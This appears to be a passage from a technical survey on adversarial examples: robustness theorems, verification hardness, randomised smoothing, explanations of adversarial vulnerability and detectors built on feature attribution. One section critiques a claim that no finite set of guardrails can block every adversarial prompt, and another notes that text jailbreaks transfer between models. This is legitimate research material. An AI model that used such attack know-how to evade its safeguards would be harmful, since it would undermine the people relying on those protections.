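Even when a robust classifier exists, it can be hard to learn from a limited number of examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for two classes drawn from spherical normal distributions in d dimensions, with means θ and −θ. Each entry of θ has a magnitude of about 1, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ proportional to d^¼.

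A single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% standard accuracy. To withstand ℓ∞ changes of size ε, the number of examples n has to satisfy

c / log d ≤ n / (ε²√d) ≤ c′,

where c and c′ are constants. With fewer examples than the lower limit, any learning method's expected robust accuracy is barely above 50%. For data of CIFAR-10 size, √d is about 55.

A rough calculation shows where √d comes from. Suppose the learner reverses the sign of the negative examples, averages all the examples, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. The signal in a new example contributes about d to the classifier's score. An attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With one training example, the weights are mostly noise and this sum is about dσ, so the attack succeeds once ε exceeds about 1/σ. Averaging n examples reduces the noise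 to σ/√n, so the learner needs about ε²σ² examples, which is proportional to ε²√d.

The result holds for every learning method and assumes nothing about computing power, but it depends heavily on how the data are distributed. Schmidt and colleagues also studied data in which every value is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again needed many more examples to be robust, but rounding each value to +1 or −1 before classifying removed the need for extra examples. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding step to an MNIST network made it almost as robust as the best published models at ε = 0.1.

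CIFAR-10 has no such shortcut. An adversarially trained network classified almost all its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of test images. The later gains from synthetic images are consistent with a shortage of training data, although the theorem can't be used to predict how many images a real network needs.

### Learning by majority vote

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, asked when robust learning is possible for every distribution of data. Their answer depends on the VC dimension of a set of classifiers, the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane, for example, have a VC dimension of 3. A finite VC dimension is enough for ordinary learning, and the learner can choose the classifier in the set that makes the fewest training errors.

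A learner that must choose a classifier from a given set can fail to learn robustly, even when the set has VC dimension 1 and contains a perfectly robust classifier. Montasser and colleagues constructed such a set, in which the classifiers agree on all the clean images but each has its own weak spots among the altered ones. The learner can find only the weak spots near its training examples, so it may choose a classifier that fails elsewhere.

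No two classifiers in the basic construction share a weak spot, so a majority vote of any three is right everywhere. The vote is usually not in the original set of classifiers, and a learner that is allowed to return such a combination is called improper. Montasser and colleagues proved that an improper learner can succeed for any set with a finite VC dimension, whatever changes the attacker is allowed to make. Their method sometimes needed a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension.

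Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, reduced this to a linear number with a simpler method. The learner draws many random samples from its training set, finds a classifier with the lowest robust training error on each, and takes a majority vote. If the set contains a perfectly robust classifier, the vote's robust error is at most of order

(v + log(1/δ)) / n,

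where v is the VC dimension, n is the number of examples and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The method works because a single altered image fools only a small share of the classifiers, even if every classifier has some image that fools it.

The vote may still need a very large number of classifiers. Montasser proved that for some sets, a learner that relies on such robust training runs needs at least 2^(v+1) − 1 runs, however much data it has, while ordinary learning needs only three comparable ones.

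Neither theorem gives a useful guarantee for current image networks. These networks' VC dimensions are finite but typically in the millions or more, far above the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10's training set. The learner also has to minimize robust training error exactly, whereas adversarial training with PGD only approximates the minimum.

### The law of robustness

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) shows how large a robust network must be if it fits its training data closely. The paper measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio between a change in the output and the ℓ2 size of the change in the input. If the constant is 1, an attacker must change the input by at least 1 in ℓ2 norm to move the output from +1 to 0.

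They made three assumptions:

- the function depends smoothly on p parameters of limited size;
- the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any smooth function of them almost always stays very close to its average;
- the labels contain some noise, and the function fits them more closely than the noise should allow.

With n examples in d dimensions, the Lipschitz constant is then, up to logarithmic factors and terms for the noise, at least

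√(nd / p).

The proof begins with one fixed function and random labels of +1 and −1. Under isoperimetry, a function with Lipschitz constant L can't be near +1 on a large share of the inputs and near −1 on another large share, so its chance of fitting all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L².

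For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, so a smooth fit would need on the order of 150 million parameters. With a quarter of that number, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant doubles. Fitting the labels without requiring smoothness takes only about 50,000 parameters.

Real images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. Salvatore and colleagues measured a dimension of about 20 for single CIFAR-10 classes, which lowers the requirement to about a million parameters. Most robust networks already exceed that. For ImageNet, in a discussion they called highly speculative, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that 10 billion to 100 billion parameters would be needed. Robust networks of the time had 100 million to a billion.

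The requirement also depends on how tightly smooth functions of the images concentrate around their averages. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) keeps the original formula under a weaker concentration condition, but only for models that are small relative to the dataset, which for CIFAR-10 means fewer than about 800,000 parameters. Its guarantee is weaker for larger models. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) requires no concentration condition, but its formula loses the factor of d.

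| Assumption about the images | Parameters that a smooth fit needs, roughly | For CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isoperimetry | nd | 150 million |
| Weaker concentration, larger models | n√d | 2.8 million |
| Bounded pixel values only | n | 50,000 |

These are minimum sizes, and a network that meets them may still be easy to fool. The law also concerns training data, whereas benchmarks measure accuracy on new images. It doesn't apply to a network that doesn't fit the noise in its labels. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training early could avoid the requirement, and earlier experiments had found that early stopping improves robustness.

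### How much computation does robustness take?

Even when a robust classifier exists and the data are sufficient to identify it, finding it may take too long. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) cites work by Bubeck and colleagues on this problem. They constructed tasks that are easy to learn in the ordinary sense but hard to learn robustly for any method that uses only averages over the training data, as most gradient-based methods do. In a follow-up, they extended the result to all efficient methods under a standard cryptographic assumption. Because the tasks are artificial, these results don't show that the problem occurs with photographs.

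Checking a finished network can also be hard. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. If any one of the thousands of known NP-complete problems can be solved efficiently, they all can. Another example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or not B or C".

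A small network can encode any 3-SAT problem. Let each input run from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and give the network the score

S = Σ min(1, sum of the condition's three terms) − Σ min(xᵢ, 1 − xᵢ).

The first sum runs over the m conditions, and its three terms in the example above are a, 1 − b and c. The second sum penalises inputs between 0 and 1. ReLU units can compute both, since min(1, s) = 1 − max(0, 1 − s) and min(x, 1 − x) = x − max(0, 2x − 1). S reaches m only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every condition is true. Suppose the network's label changes when S reaches m, and every input starts at 0.5. An ℓ∞ change of at most 0.5 can then change the label only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution, so a verifier that handled every network quickly would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

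This makes verification slow in the worst case only if P ≠ NP, meaning that no efficient method exists for these problems. Whether P ≠ NP is still unknown. Lance Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity blog, 3 December 2026), and he did not expect AI to resolve it quickly.

A stronger assumption has fallen. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) held that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. Through constructions like the one above, it implied that exact verification takes exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), grows roughly as

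2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains an independent refutation, and both companies published versions for the proof checker Lean.

| Hardness result | Assumption | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some tasks are hard to learn robustly from averages over the data | None beyond that restriction | Proved |
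| Some tasks are hard to learn robustly by any efficient method | A standard cryptographic assumption | Not refuted |
| No efficient method verifies every ReLU network | P ≠ NP | Open |
| Exact verification takes exponential time in the worst case | ETH | Assumption false |

The refutation will not speed up practical verifiers. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on any problem with fewer than 2^131071 variables and conditions, while the observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. Fortnow predicted in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version would ever beat existing methods for such problems. The theorems on concentration, accuracy, sample size and network size don't use ETH, so they are unaffected.

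### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids the hard verification problem by changing the classifier. *Auto-ART* credits Cohen and colleagues with establishing it as a way to certify ℓ2 robustness. They add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and the new classifier returns the label that the network most often gives to the noisy images.

Suppose the network gives the top label with probability p when the noise is centred on an image x. If an attacker moves the image by δ, the centre of the noise also moves by δ. In the worst case, the region of images given that label covers a share p of the original noise but as little as possible of the shifted noise. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, that region is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

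The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. After the attack, the distance is σΦ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖, so the top label's probability is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This stays above one half, and the label therefore stays the same, as long as

‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the certified radius is about 1.16. An attack of size 1 would leave the top label with a probability of at least 63%.

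The derivation assumes nothing about the network or the images, but nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network. Instead, the tester runs the network on many noisy copies of an image and uses a cautious lower estimate of p. If all of 100,000 copies get the same label, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.5, this test can therefore certify a radius of at most about 1.9, and each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. More noise can extend the radius, but it also makes the images harder to recognise.

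In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images as correctly classified within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reached 71% by using an image generator to remove the noise that certification adds before classifying the images. A radius of 0.5 is small for images of this size. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 picture, each value can change by about a third of one brightness level out of 255. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 1.16 guarantees robustness to ℓ∞ changes of up to about 5/255.

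At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, RobustBench's small certified network has a provable accuracy of 32%, less than half the accuracy of the best network under attack. Part of the gap exists because robustness is hard to prove. Networks that are easy to verify tend to be less accurate, and a fast verification method may fail to certify an image that is safe.

A certificate can also be wrong because of a bug in the software that produces it. If a verifier certifies a network as robust and no attack finds a counterexample, a tester usually can't tell whether the verifier is right. SoundnessBench addresses this with networks trained to contain counterexamples that are known to the testers but hard for ordinary attacks to find. A verifier that certifies such a network as robust must have a bug. *Auto-ART* reports that the benchmark exposed bugs in three established verifiers. These bugs don't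 affect the underlying theorems.

### Can any set of guardrails stop every prompt?

For language models, Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every truth. A version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin supplies the main steps:

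1. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because adding a harmless sentence to a forbidden prompt gives a longer one.
2. Choose a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. When a checker accepts a proof of the statement for some x, the program outputs x.
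4. The program needs about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed number for everything else. If n is large enough, the program is shorter than n bits, so outputting x would make the proven statement false.
5. A reliable checker therefore never accepts a proof of the statement, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts.

Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow from the proof. The unprovable statement is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a given prompt, and a guardrail doesn't need to know that length to block the prompt. Vassilev also defines the forbidden prompts as those that the policy blocks, so the policy already blocks every prompt in the proof. A system with a finite set of rules can resist every adversarial prompt by refusing everything or answering only ten approved questions. A theorem about useful guardrails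 would therefore have to specify which harmless prompts the system must answer, which Vassilev's theorem doesn't do.

Vassilev extends the theorem to real systems, which limit prompt length, but that version has a further gap. The "fixed" part of the program includes the checker, so n has to be larger than the checker. But with a limited prompt length, only finitely many statements of this kind are true, and a large enough checker could list them all. Nobody could build such a checker, but the theorem is supposed to cover every checker.

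The conclusion may still be true of useful chatbots, since language offers endless ways to disguise a request. But the evidence for that comes from successful attacks, and the proof adds little. NIST, where Vassilev works, announced the paper's publication in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in June 2026 and presented it as support for continuous monitoring and updating.

Even a valid proof that a successful prompt exists would not show how hard it is to find. Suppose a chatbot released dangerous information only to someone who typed a random 128-bit password. A working prompt would exist, but finding it at a trillion guesses a second would take about 5 × 10¹⁸ years on average. Vassilev acknowledges that the proof gives attackers no method for finding such a prompt, and recommends searching for new attacks, updating the guardrails and preparing to recover from failures, so that finding an exploit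 takes more resources than attackers have.

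## Why is there still no accepted theory?

The theorems in the last section concern idealised data, so they don't explain why networks trained on real images fail in the ways they do. Gorton and Lewis list six facts that an explanation should cover:

- Almost every neural network has adversarial examples.
- The changes look like noise.
- Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.
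- Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and lowers clean accuracy.
- Adversarially trained networks are easier to interpret.
- A network trained only on attacked images with labels that look wrong can still classify clean images.

They drew up the list to argue for superposition, and it leaves out facts that might favour other accounts. For example, an attacker can usually choose which wrong label the network gives. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that this takes only a modestly larger change to the image than causing any error at all, and that the difference shrinks as images get more pixels. They also proved that high-dimensional geometry would produce this pattern if each label covered at least a fixed share of all possible images.

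### Four accounts compared

In the table, "predicts" means a fact follows from an account's central claim, "accommodates" means it follows only with a further assumption, and "leaves open" means the account gives no reason to expect it. Several ratings are debatable.

| Fact | Linearity | Data | Geometry | Superposition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks exist for almost every network | Predicts | Predicts | Predicts | Predicts |
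| They look like noise | Accommodates | Accommodates | Accommodates | Predicts |
| They transfer | Accommodates | Predicts | Leaves open | Accommodates |
| They are costly to train away | Accommodates | Predicts | Predicts | Predicts |
| Robust networks are easier to interpret | Leaves open | Accommodates | Leaves open | Predicts |
| Mislabelled attacked images teach clean accuracy | Accommodates | Predicts | Leaves open | Accommodates |

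The existence of attacks can't separate the accounts, because researchers designed all four to explain it.

Superposition best explains why attacks look like noise. An attack that slightly activates hundreds of unrelated features shouldn't resemble any particular object. The other accounts need an assumption about what the harmful patterns look like. In a linear model, for instance, the attack moves each pixel up or down according to the sign of its weight, which looks like noise only if the weights do.

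The data account explains transfer most simply, since networks trained on similar images should learn similar fragile patterns. Geometry may explain why every image is close to an error, but not why two networks make the same error. Superposition explains transfer only if the networks arrange their features in similar ways, and Stevinson and colleagues found some evidence that they do. When the researchers trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights, the patterns of overlap between class directions had correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 across runs. But when they started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, the classes ended up in a random order each time.

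The transfer of attacks between networks may be weak evidence for any of the accounts. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) points out that if two networks compute the same function, any attack on the input that works on one also works on the other, whatever makes the function fragile. Their internal activations can still differ, so an attack that directly alters one network's activations will typically fail on the other. The paper reports this pattern in image classifiers.

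Adversarial training takes extra compute because the attacks have to be run, which needs no theory to explain. It also lowers accuracy and requires larger networks. These effects do need explaining, and three accounts predict some drawback of this kind. In the data account, a robust network has to give up useful patterns. In the superposition account, it has to store fewer features per dimension. In the geometry account, it has to make errors far rarer to push them slightly further from typical inputs.

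Superposition fits the interpretability of robust networks well, because a neuron can have a single meaning if features don't overlap. The data account explains it only if the patterns that survive small changes are the ones people recognise. There is some suggestive evidence for the geometric account, since Salvatore and colleagues found a few recognisable animals among the images that the most robust networks confidently accept. But a set of images can be low-dimensional without containing anything recognisable. Even for the most robust networks, the main directions of variation in the accepted images matched those of real photographs only slightly better than chance.

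Ilyas and colleagues designed the experiment with mislabelled images to test the data account, and the result matched their prediction. Gorton and Lewis suggest that attacks contain interfering combinations of useful features, but this doesn't explain the result by itself. In the earlier three-feature example, the best attack from feature 1 to feature 3 raises feature 2 more than feature 3. Unless a new network packs its features in the same way, training on such inputs could teach it that feature 2 indicates label 3, which is wrong on clean inputs. The linear account can explain the result too, because an attack on a linear model is a faint copy of the signs of its weights. But learning from this copy helps on clean images only if the weights capture a useful pattern, which is the data account's central claim.

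### Real images break the theorems' assumptions

Shafahi and colleagues' theorem says little about tightly packed classes, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how tightly real ones are packed. For each class they found a box that contained all its images, lined up with the main directions in which those images vary, and wrote its volume as

volume = e^(−λn),

where n is the number of pixel values. For pictures of seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96.

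The theorem guarantees adversarial examples only if the average squared change per pixel value exceeds about λ/π. At 64 × 64 pixels, λ was 1.82, so the change would have to exceed 0.58. For comparison, two images of random pixels differ by about 0.17. The real attacks needed a change of at most 0.00067 to fool each network on 90% of the seed pictures it had classified correctly, so the theorem can't explain why the attacks worked. The λ values are rough because the team had to add many altered copies of each picture to calculate them, but the gap is almost 900-fold.

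(They also corrected the exponent in the published theorem from −2πε² to −πε². In the earlier example of ten classes that divide the space evenly, this lowers the guarantee at ε = 1 from 99.7% to 93.1%. For an ℓ2 change of about 1.7, the guarantee now disappears once a class's peak density reaches about 150,000 times that of evenly spread images, instead of 2 billion.)

Tight packing doesn't prove that a robust classifier is possible, because the classes must also be far enough apart. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider that separation generally intractable to check for real images.

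### Robust networks differ in many ways at once

Most of the evidence from real networks compares ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which differ in accuracy, confidence, the patterns they use and how they store those patterns. Several accounts can explain the same difference. Salvatore and colleagues argue that the data account can't explain why robust networks' high-confidence sets have far fewer dimensions. But a network that ignored fragile patterns would be harder to fool, and that alone could lower the dimension they measured.

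The word "dimension" also causes confusion. In the geometric accounts, more dimensions in the image or in the high-confidence set make a network easier to fool. In the superposition account, more dimensions inside the network leave more room for features and make it harder to fool. The two claims are compatible because they refer to different spaces.

Researchers can change a real network's robustness, but they have no direct way to change its superposition, and they disagree about what happens to superposition when robustness rises. Gorton and Lewis found signs that it falls. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it can rise or fall. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer and calculated every feature's share pᵢ of the total activation. The effective number of features is then

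F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ).

Three features with equal shares give an F of 3, while shares of 80%, 10% and 10% give about 1.9. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition.

In small networks classifying two classes, adversarial training increased F by up to a factor of two. With ten classes, it reduced F by up to 60%. Narrow networks lost features, while wide ones gained them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, F fell by up to half in the early layers and grew up to fourfold in the deepest ones.

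These results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that robustness requires less superposition. They don't necessarily conflict with Gorton and Lewis's measurements. Those networks had to separate 1,000 ImageNet classes, and Bereska and colleagues also expect a network to lose features when a task is hard for its size. F doesn't measure harmful overlap, so a network might store more features in a safer arrangement. F also depends on how well the autoencoder recovers the features.

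### Are some of the accounts compatible?

The data account concerns which patterns a network learns, and superposition concerns how it stores them, so both could be true. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tried to connect them using the same kind of toy network as Gorton and Lewis. Elimadi multiplied 30 of its 100 features by 6 to make them strong and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them weak, and counted the weak ones as non-robust. In all four settings tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. In the two settings where features were rarest, an ordinary network kept all 100. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by removing non-robust features, which leaves fewer to pack together.

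However, the set-up makes this result very likely. The attacker's budget was 10% of the average input's size, which comes to at least 0.9, while a faint feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attack can erase or fake any faint feature. Dropping a faint feature also adds little to the network's loss, since missing a strong one adds about 900 times as much. In Ilyas and colleagues' definition, a fragile feature predicts a label, but this network only reconstructs its inputs and has no labels. Elimadi acknowledges that the set-up only approximates that definition. The explanation also can't account for the wide networks that gained features in Bereska and colleagues' experiments.

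The two accounts disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues say fragility depends on the data and on the changes the attacker is allowed to make. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether its direction overlaps with those that matter for the decision. They also expect that attacks exploiting this overlap will produce inputs unlike natural ones. But Salvatore and colleagues cite a 2019 study by David Stutz and colleagues that found adversarial examples within the range of natural images too, so overlap probably doesn't explain all of them.

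### Tables and text

Most of this theory concerns small changes to continuous values such as pixels, and assumes that these changes don't alter what the input means. That assumption often fails for tables because, as *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* explains, a numerically small change can alter what a record means.

The linear account is also weaker for models with few inputs. The best attack on the earlier linear model moved its score about 55 times as far as random noise did, but for a loan record with 28 columns the ratio would be only about 5. Yet TabularBench's attacks reduced at least one ordinary loan model to 0% robust accuracy, and adding up thousands of tiny changes can't explain that result.

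For text, researchers would first need a measure of distance between prompts that reflects their meaning. The facts to be explained may also differ between text and images. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* reports that text jailbreaks transfer well between models that accept both text and images, but image jailbreaks do not. It explains this by treating image jailbreaks as attacks on the model's internal representations.

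### Experiments that would separate the accounts

Researchers could test the superposition theory by reducing the overlap between features without adversarial training, keeping clean accuracy the same, and running AutoAttack. Stevinson and colleagues have come closest, using vision transformers. They widened the layer before the class scores from two dimensions to ten, which cut the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12. Accuracy under PGD hardly improved, but they had changed the overlap in only one layer.

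A full test would have to reduce overlap throughout the network. Bereska and colleagues suggest changing the architecture, for example by using softmax linear units. Cammarata's version of InceptionV1 with interpretable neurons is another candidate. If overlap fell in every layer and the network remained as easy to fool, superposition would not be the main cause. If robust accuracy rose sharply, researchers could repeat the mislabelled-image experiment with attacks on the new network. If a model trained on those attacked images were still accurate on clean ones, the new network would still be using fragile patterns, and the data account would not easily explain why that network had become harder to fool.

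In their geometric account, Salvatore and colleagues argue that a network can't be robust unless its high-confidence sets have few dimensions. Researchers could test this without any training by multiplying all of a robust network's scores by the same number greater than 1, which makes the network more confident but leaves its true robust accuracy unchanged. If the measured dimension then rose from about 250 towards the 3,060 of an ordinary network, low dimension as they measure it would not be necessary for robustness.

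Testing whether low dimension causes robustness would require training new networks. Researchers could, for example, train a network to resist attacks that start from random noise and then test it with attacks that start from photographs. If the measured dimension fell to 250 but the photographs were as easy to attack as before, low dimension would not be enough to make a network robust. A rise in robust accuracy would be harder to interpret, because resistance learned on noise might carry over to photographs for reasons unrelated to dimension.

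A third experiment could compare the data and superposition accounts by measuring how well attacks transfer between networks. Researchers would train pairs of networks on the same images, with their class directions fixed in advance. Both networks would have the same arrangement of directions in some pairs and different arrangements in others. In a toy network, Stevinson and colleagues have already kept one class's direction at right angles to the rest, and attacks between the other classes then left that class's inputs unchanged.

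If attacks transferred equally well whether or not two networks arranged their classes the same way, a shared class arrangement would not explain transfer, although shared arrangements in earlier layers still might. If transfer dropped sharply when the arrangements differed but clean accuracy did not, learning from the same data would not be enough to explain transfer. The networks pretrained on ImageNet can't replace this experiment because, although their class arrangements differ, they all started from the same weights, which could also make attacks transfer.

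## How can an explanation of a decision reveal an attack?

Researchers disagree about why attacks work, but they may still be able to detect them. If an attacked picture of a car gets the label "cat", something in it must have raised the score for "cat", and it may not be what raises that score in pictures of real cats. Feature attribution is a way to check this, because it scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the model's output.

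### How attribution scores work

The simplest scores come from the same kind of gradient that attackers use. A gradient saliency map shows, for each pixel value, how fast the score z_c of the predicted class changes as that value changes:

saliencyᵢ = |∂z_c / ∂xᵢ|.

One backward pass through the network can calculate the whole map. But the gradient measures how sensitive a score is to a tiny change in the input, which can differ from how much the input contributed to the score. If a pattern has already raised a score as high as it will go, the gradient can be close to zero even though the pattern determined the answer.

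Other methods hide parts of the input and run the model again. Leave-one-out hides each feature separately and records how far the output falls, which can count a shared effect twice. Suppose a network monitor estimates the chance that a connection is malicious from two features, failed logins and an unusual port. The estimate is 10% with both features hidden, 30% with only the logins visible, 20% with only the port visible, and 90% with both visible. Hiding the logins lowers the estimate by 70 points, and hiding the port lowers it by 60. These drops add up to 130 points, but the two features together raised the estimate by only 80.

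Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide up exactly those 80 points. Let M be the number of features and v(S) the output when the model knows only the features in the set S. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The factorials average the feature's effect over every order in which the model could learn the features. With two features there are only two orders, so

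- failed logins: ½(30 − 10) + ½(90 − 20) = 45 points
- unusual port: ½(20 − 10) + ½(90 − 30) = 35 points.

An exact calculation needs the output for every combination of features, which is about 550 billion combinations for a record with 39 columns. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, approximates the values. It replaces hidden features with values from a set of ordinary background examples, and it explains the output as

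f(x) ≈ φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M,

where φ₀ is the average output on the background examples. A version called KernelSHAP works on any model by trying a sample of the combinations. DeepExplainer, a version for neural networks, passes the contributions back through the layers.

### SHAP signatures

Fidel and colleagues start from the distinction between robust and non-robust features. A small change cannot remove a car's wheels, so an attack mostly alters fragile patterns, and the new label should depend on fragile patterns more than usual. Their detector looks for this in the network's last hidden layer:

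1. They run clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images through a ResNet-56 that classifies 93.39% of clean test images correctly.
2. For each image, DeepExplainer scores how much each of the layer's 64 neurons contributes to each of the ten classes. These 640 numbers are the image's signature.
3. They train a second network on the signatures of 19,463 clean and 10,134 attacked images.
4. Given the signature of a new image, the second network outputs a score for how likely the image is to be attacked.

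In one illustration, the signatures of three ordinary car images share five distinctive rows of values, and those of three ordinary cat images share a patch of high values. When PGD alters a car image so that it is classified as a cat, its signature keeps two of the five rows and gains part of the cats' patch. Fidel and colleagues speculate that the two surviving rows are robust car features.

The detector had an AUC of 96.6% on CIFAR-10 and 96.7% on MNIST. A second experiment imitated unknown attacks by leaving one combination of attack and norm out of the training set at a time and testing on that combination. The AUC hardly changed (96.5% and 97.3%). This is a mild test of how the detector handles new attacks, because leaving out PGD under one norm can still leave PGD under another in the training set.

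It is also unclear how much the explanation itself contributes. A class score in the final layer is a weighted sum of the 64 activations aᵢ, and for a weighted sum the exact Shapley value is

φᵢ = wᵢ(aᵢ − average of aᵢ).

If SHAP explains the class scores, the signature is therefore the 64 activations, shifted and multiplied by fixed weights. If it explains the probabilities, the relationship is more complicated, but the signature is still computed from the same 64 activations. Fidel and colleagues do not report a comparison with a detector trained directly on those activations, which would have the same information. Their result shows that the last layer holds signs of an attack, but it does not show that SHAP is needed to find them.

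They did not test an attacker who tries to fool both the detector and the classifier. They left this to future work and noted that it would be difficult because the SHAP calculation is not differentiable.

### The spread of the scores

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, used leave-one-out on the pixels. They set each pixel value to zero in turn and record the drop in the probability of the predicted class c:

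φᵢ = f(x)_c − f(x with value i set to 0)_c.

They found that these scores are more spread out for attacked images than for clean ones. They measure the spread with the interquartile range, the distance between the scores one-quarter and three-quarters of the way up the ranking. The basic detector flags an image if this range is above a threshold.

Yang and colleagues conjecture that attacks push images into an unstable region of the network's decision surface. Low confidence near a boundary between two labels would widen the spread. With two labels, a small change Δz in the difference between their scores changes the probability p by about p(1 − p)Δz. This factor is about 0.001 when the network is 99.9% confident and 0.24 when it is 60% confident, so hiding the same pixel moves the probability about 240 times as far in the second case. The spread therefore partly measures low confidence,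 and an attack can escape the basic detector by making the network very confident in the wrong label.

To catch such attacks, the full method also measures how hiding each pixel changes neurons in the middle layers. A simple classifier, logistic regression, then combines the spreads from all these neurons. Yang and colleagues trained it on 1,000 attacked images and their 1,000 originals, and tested it on the same number of new ones. They used six attacks:

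- the fast gradient sign method and PGD;
- C&W, Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for a small change and has a setting for how confident the wrong answer should be;
- DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a boundary;
- JSMA, which tries to change few pixels;
- Boundary Attack, which sees only the model's labels.

The table gives the share of attacks detected on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet at a 5% false positive rate.

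| Attack in the test | Detector trained on the same attack | Detector trained only on C&W |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 98% | 48% |
| Fast gradient sign | 99% | 14% |
| DeepFool | 96% | 96% |
| JSMA | 82% | 91% |
| Boundary Attack | 99% | 97% |

(The PGD images in the last column seem to include weaker attacks than those in the middle one.)

Yang and colleagues conclude that the detector transfers to unknown attacks. That holds for three of the five attacks, but 14% is a poor result for the oldest and simplest one. At a 1% false positive rate, even detectors trained on the same attack they were tested on caught between 46% and 96% of adversarial examples. On CIFAR-100 with a DenseNet, the rate for C&W was only 7%.

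Detection also depends on the confidence of the attacks in the training set. After training on C&W attacks of mixed confidence, the detector caught 94% of high-confidence attacks but only 21% of low-confidence ones, at a 5% false positive rate. It had caught 98% of the low-confidence attacks when trained on that attack. The low-confidence images in the two tests appear to be the same, because a rival detector has identical scores on both sets. None of the six attacks was designed to evade the detector.

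### Neurons for eyes, noses and mouths

The numbers in a SHAP signature mean little to a person. Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, instead looked for neurons tied to parts of the face. Their detector, AmI, works on VGG-Face, a network that identifies people in photographs:

1. They paste other people's noses onto a face and note which neurons change by more than the median for their layer.
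2. They paste the original nose onto other faces and note which neurons change by no more than the median.
3. They keep the neurons that pass both tests, using ten training images, and repeat the process for the mouth and each eye. Fewer than 20 neurons per layer pass for any one part of the face.
4. They make a copy of the network that strengthens these neurons and weakens the others, without any retraining.
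5. They run each new photograph through both networks and flag it if the answers differ.

If the network recognised someone by the eyes and nose, strengthening the neurons that respond to those features should not change the answer. The answer should change if an attack worked through other neurons.

Tao and colleagues tested AmI on seven types of attack, including printed patches, fake glasses and three versions of C&W. AmI detected 94% of attacks on average and wrongly flagged 9.91% of clean photographs. Feature squeezing, an older detector, caught 55% and wrongly flagged 23.32%. AmI's false positive rate is still high, since a door lock using it would stop about one in ten legitimate visitors.

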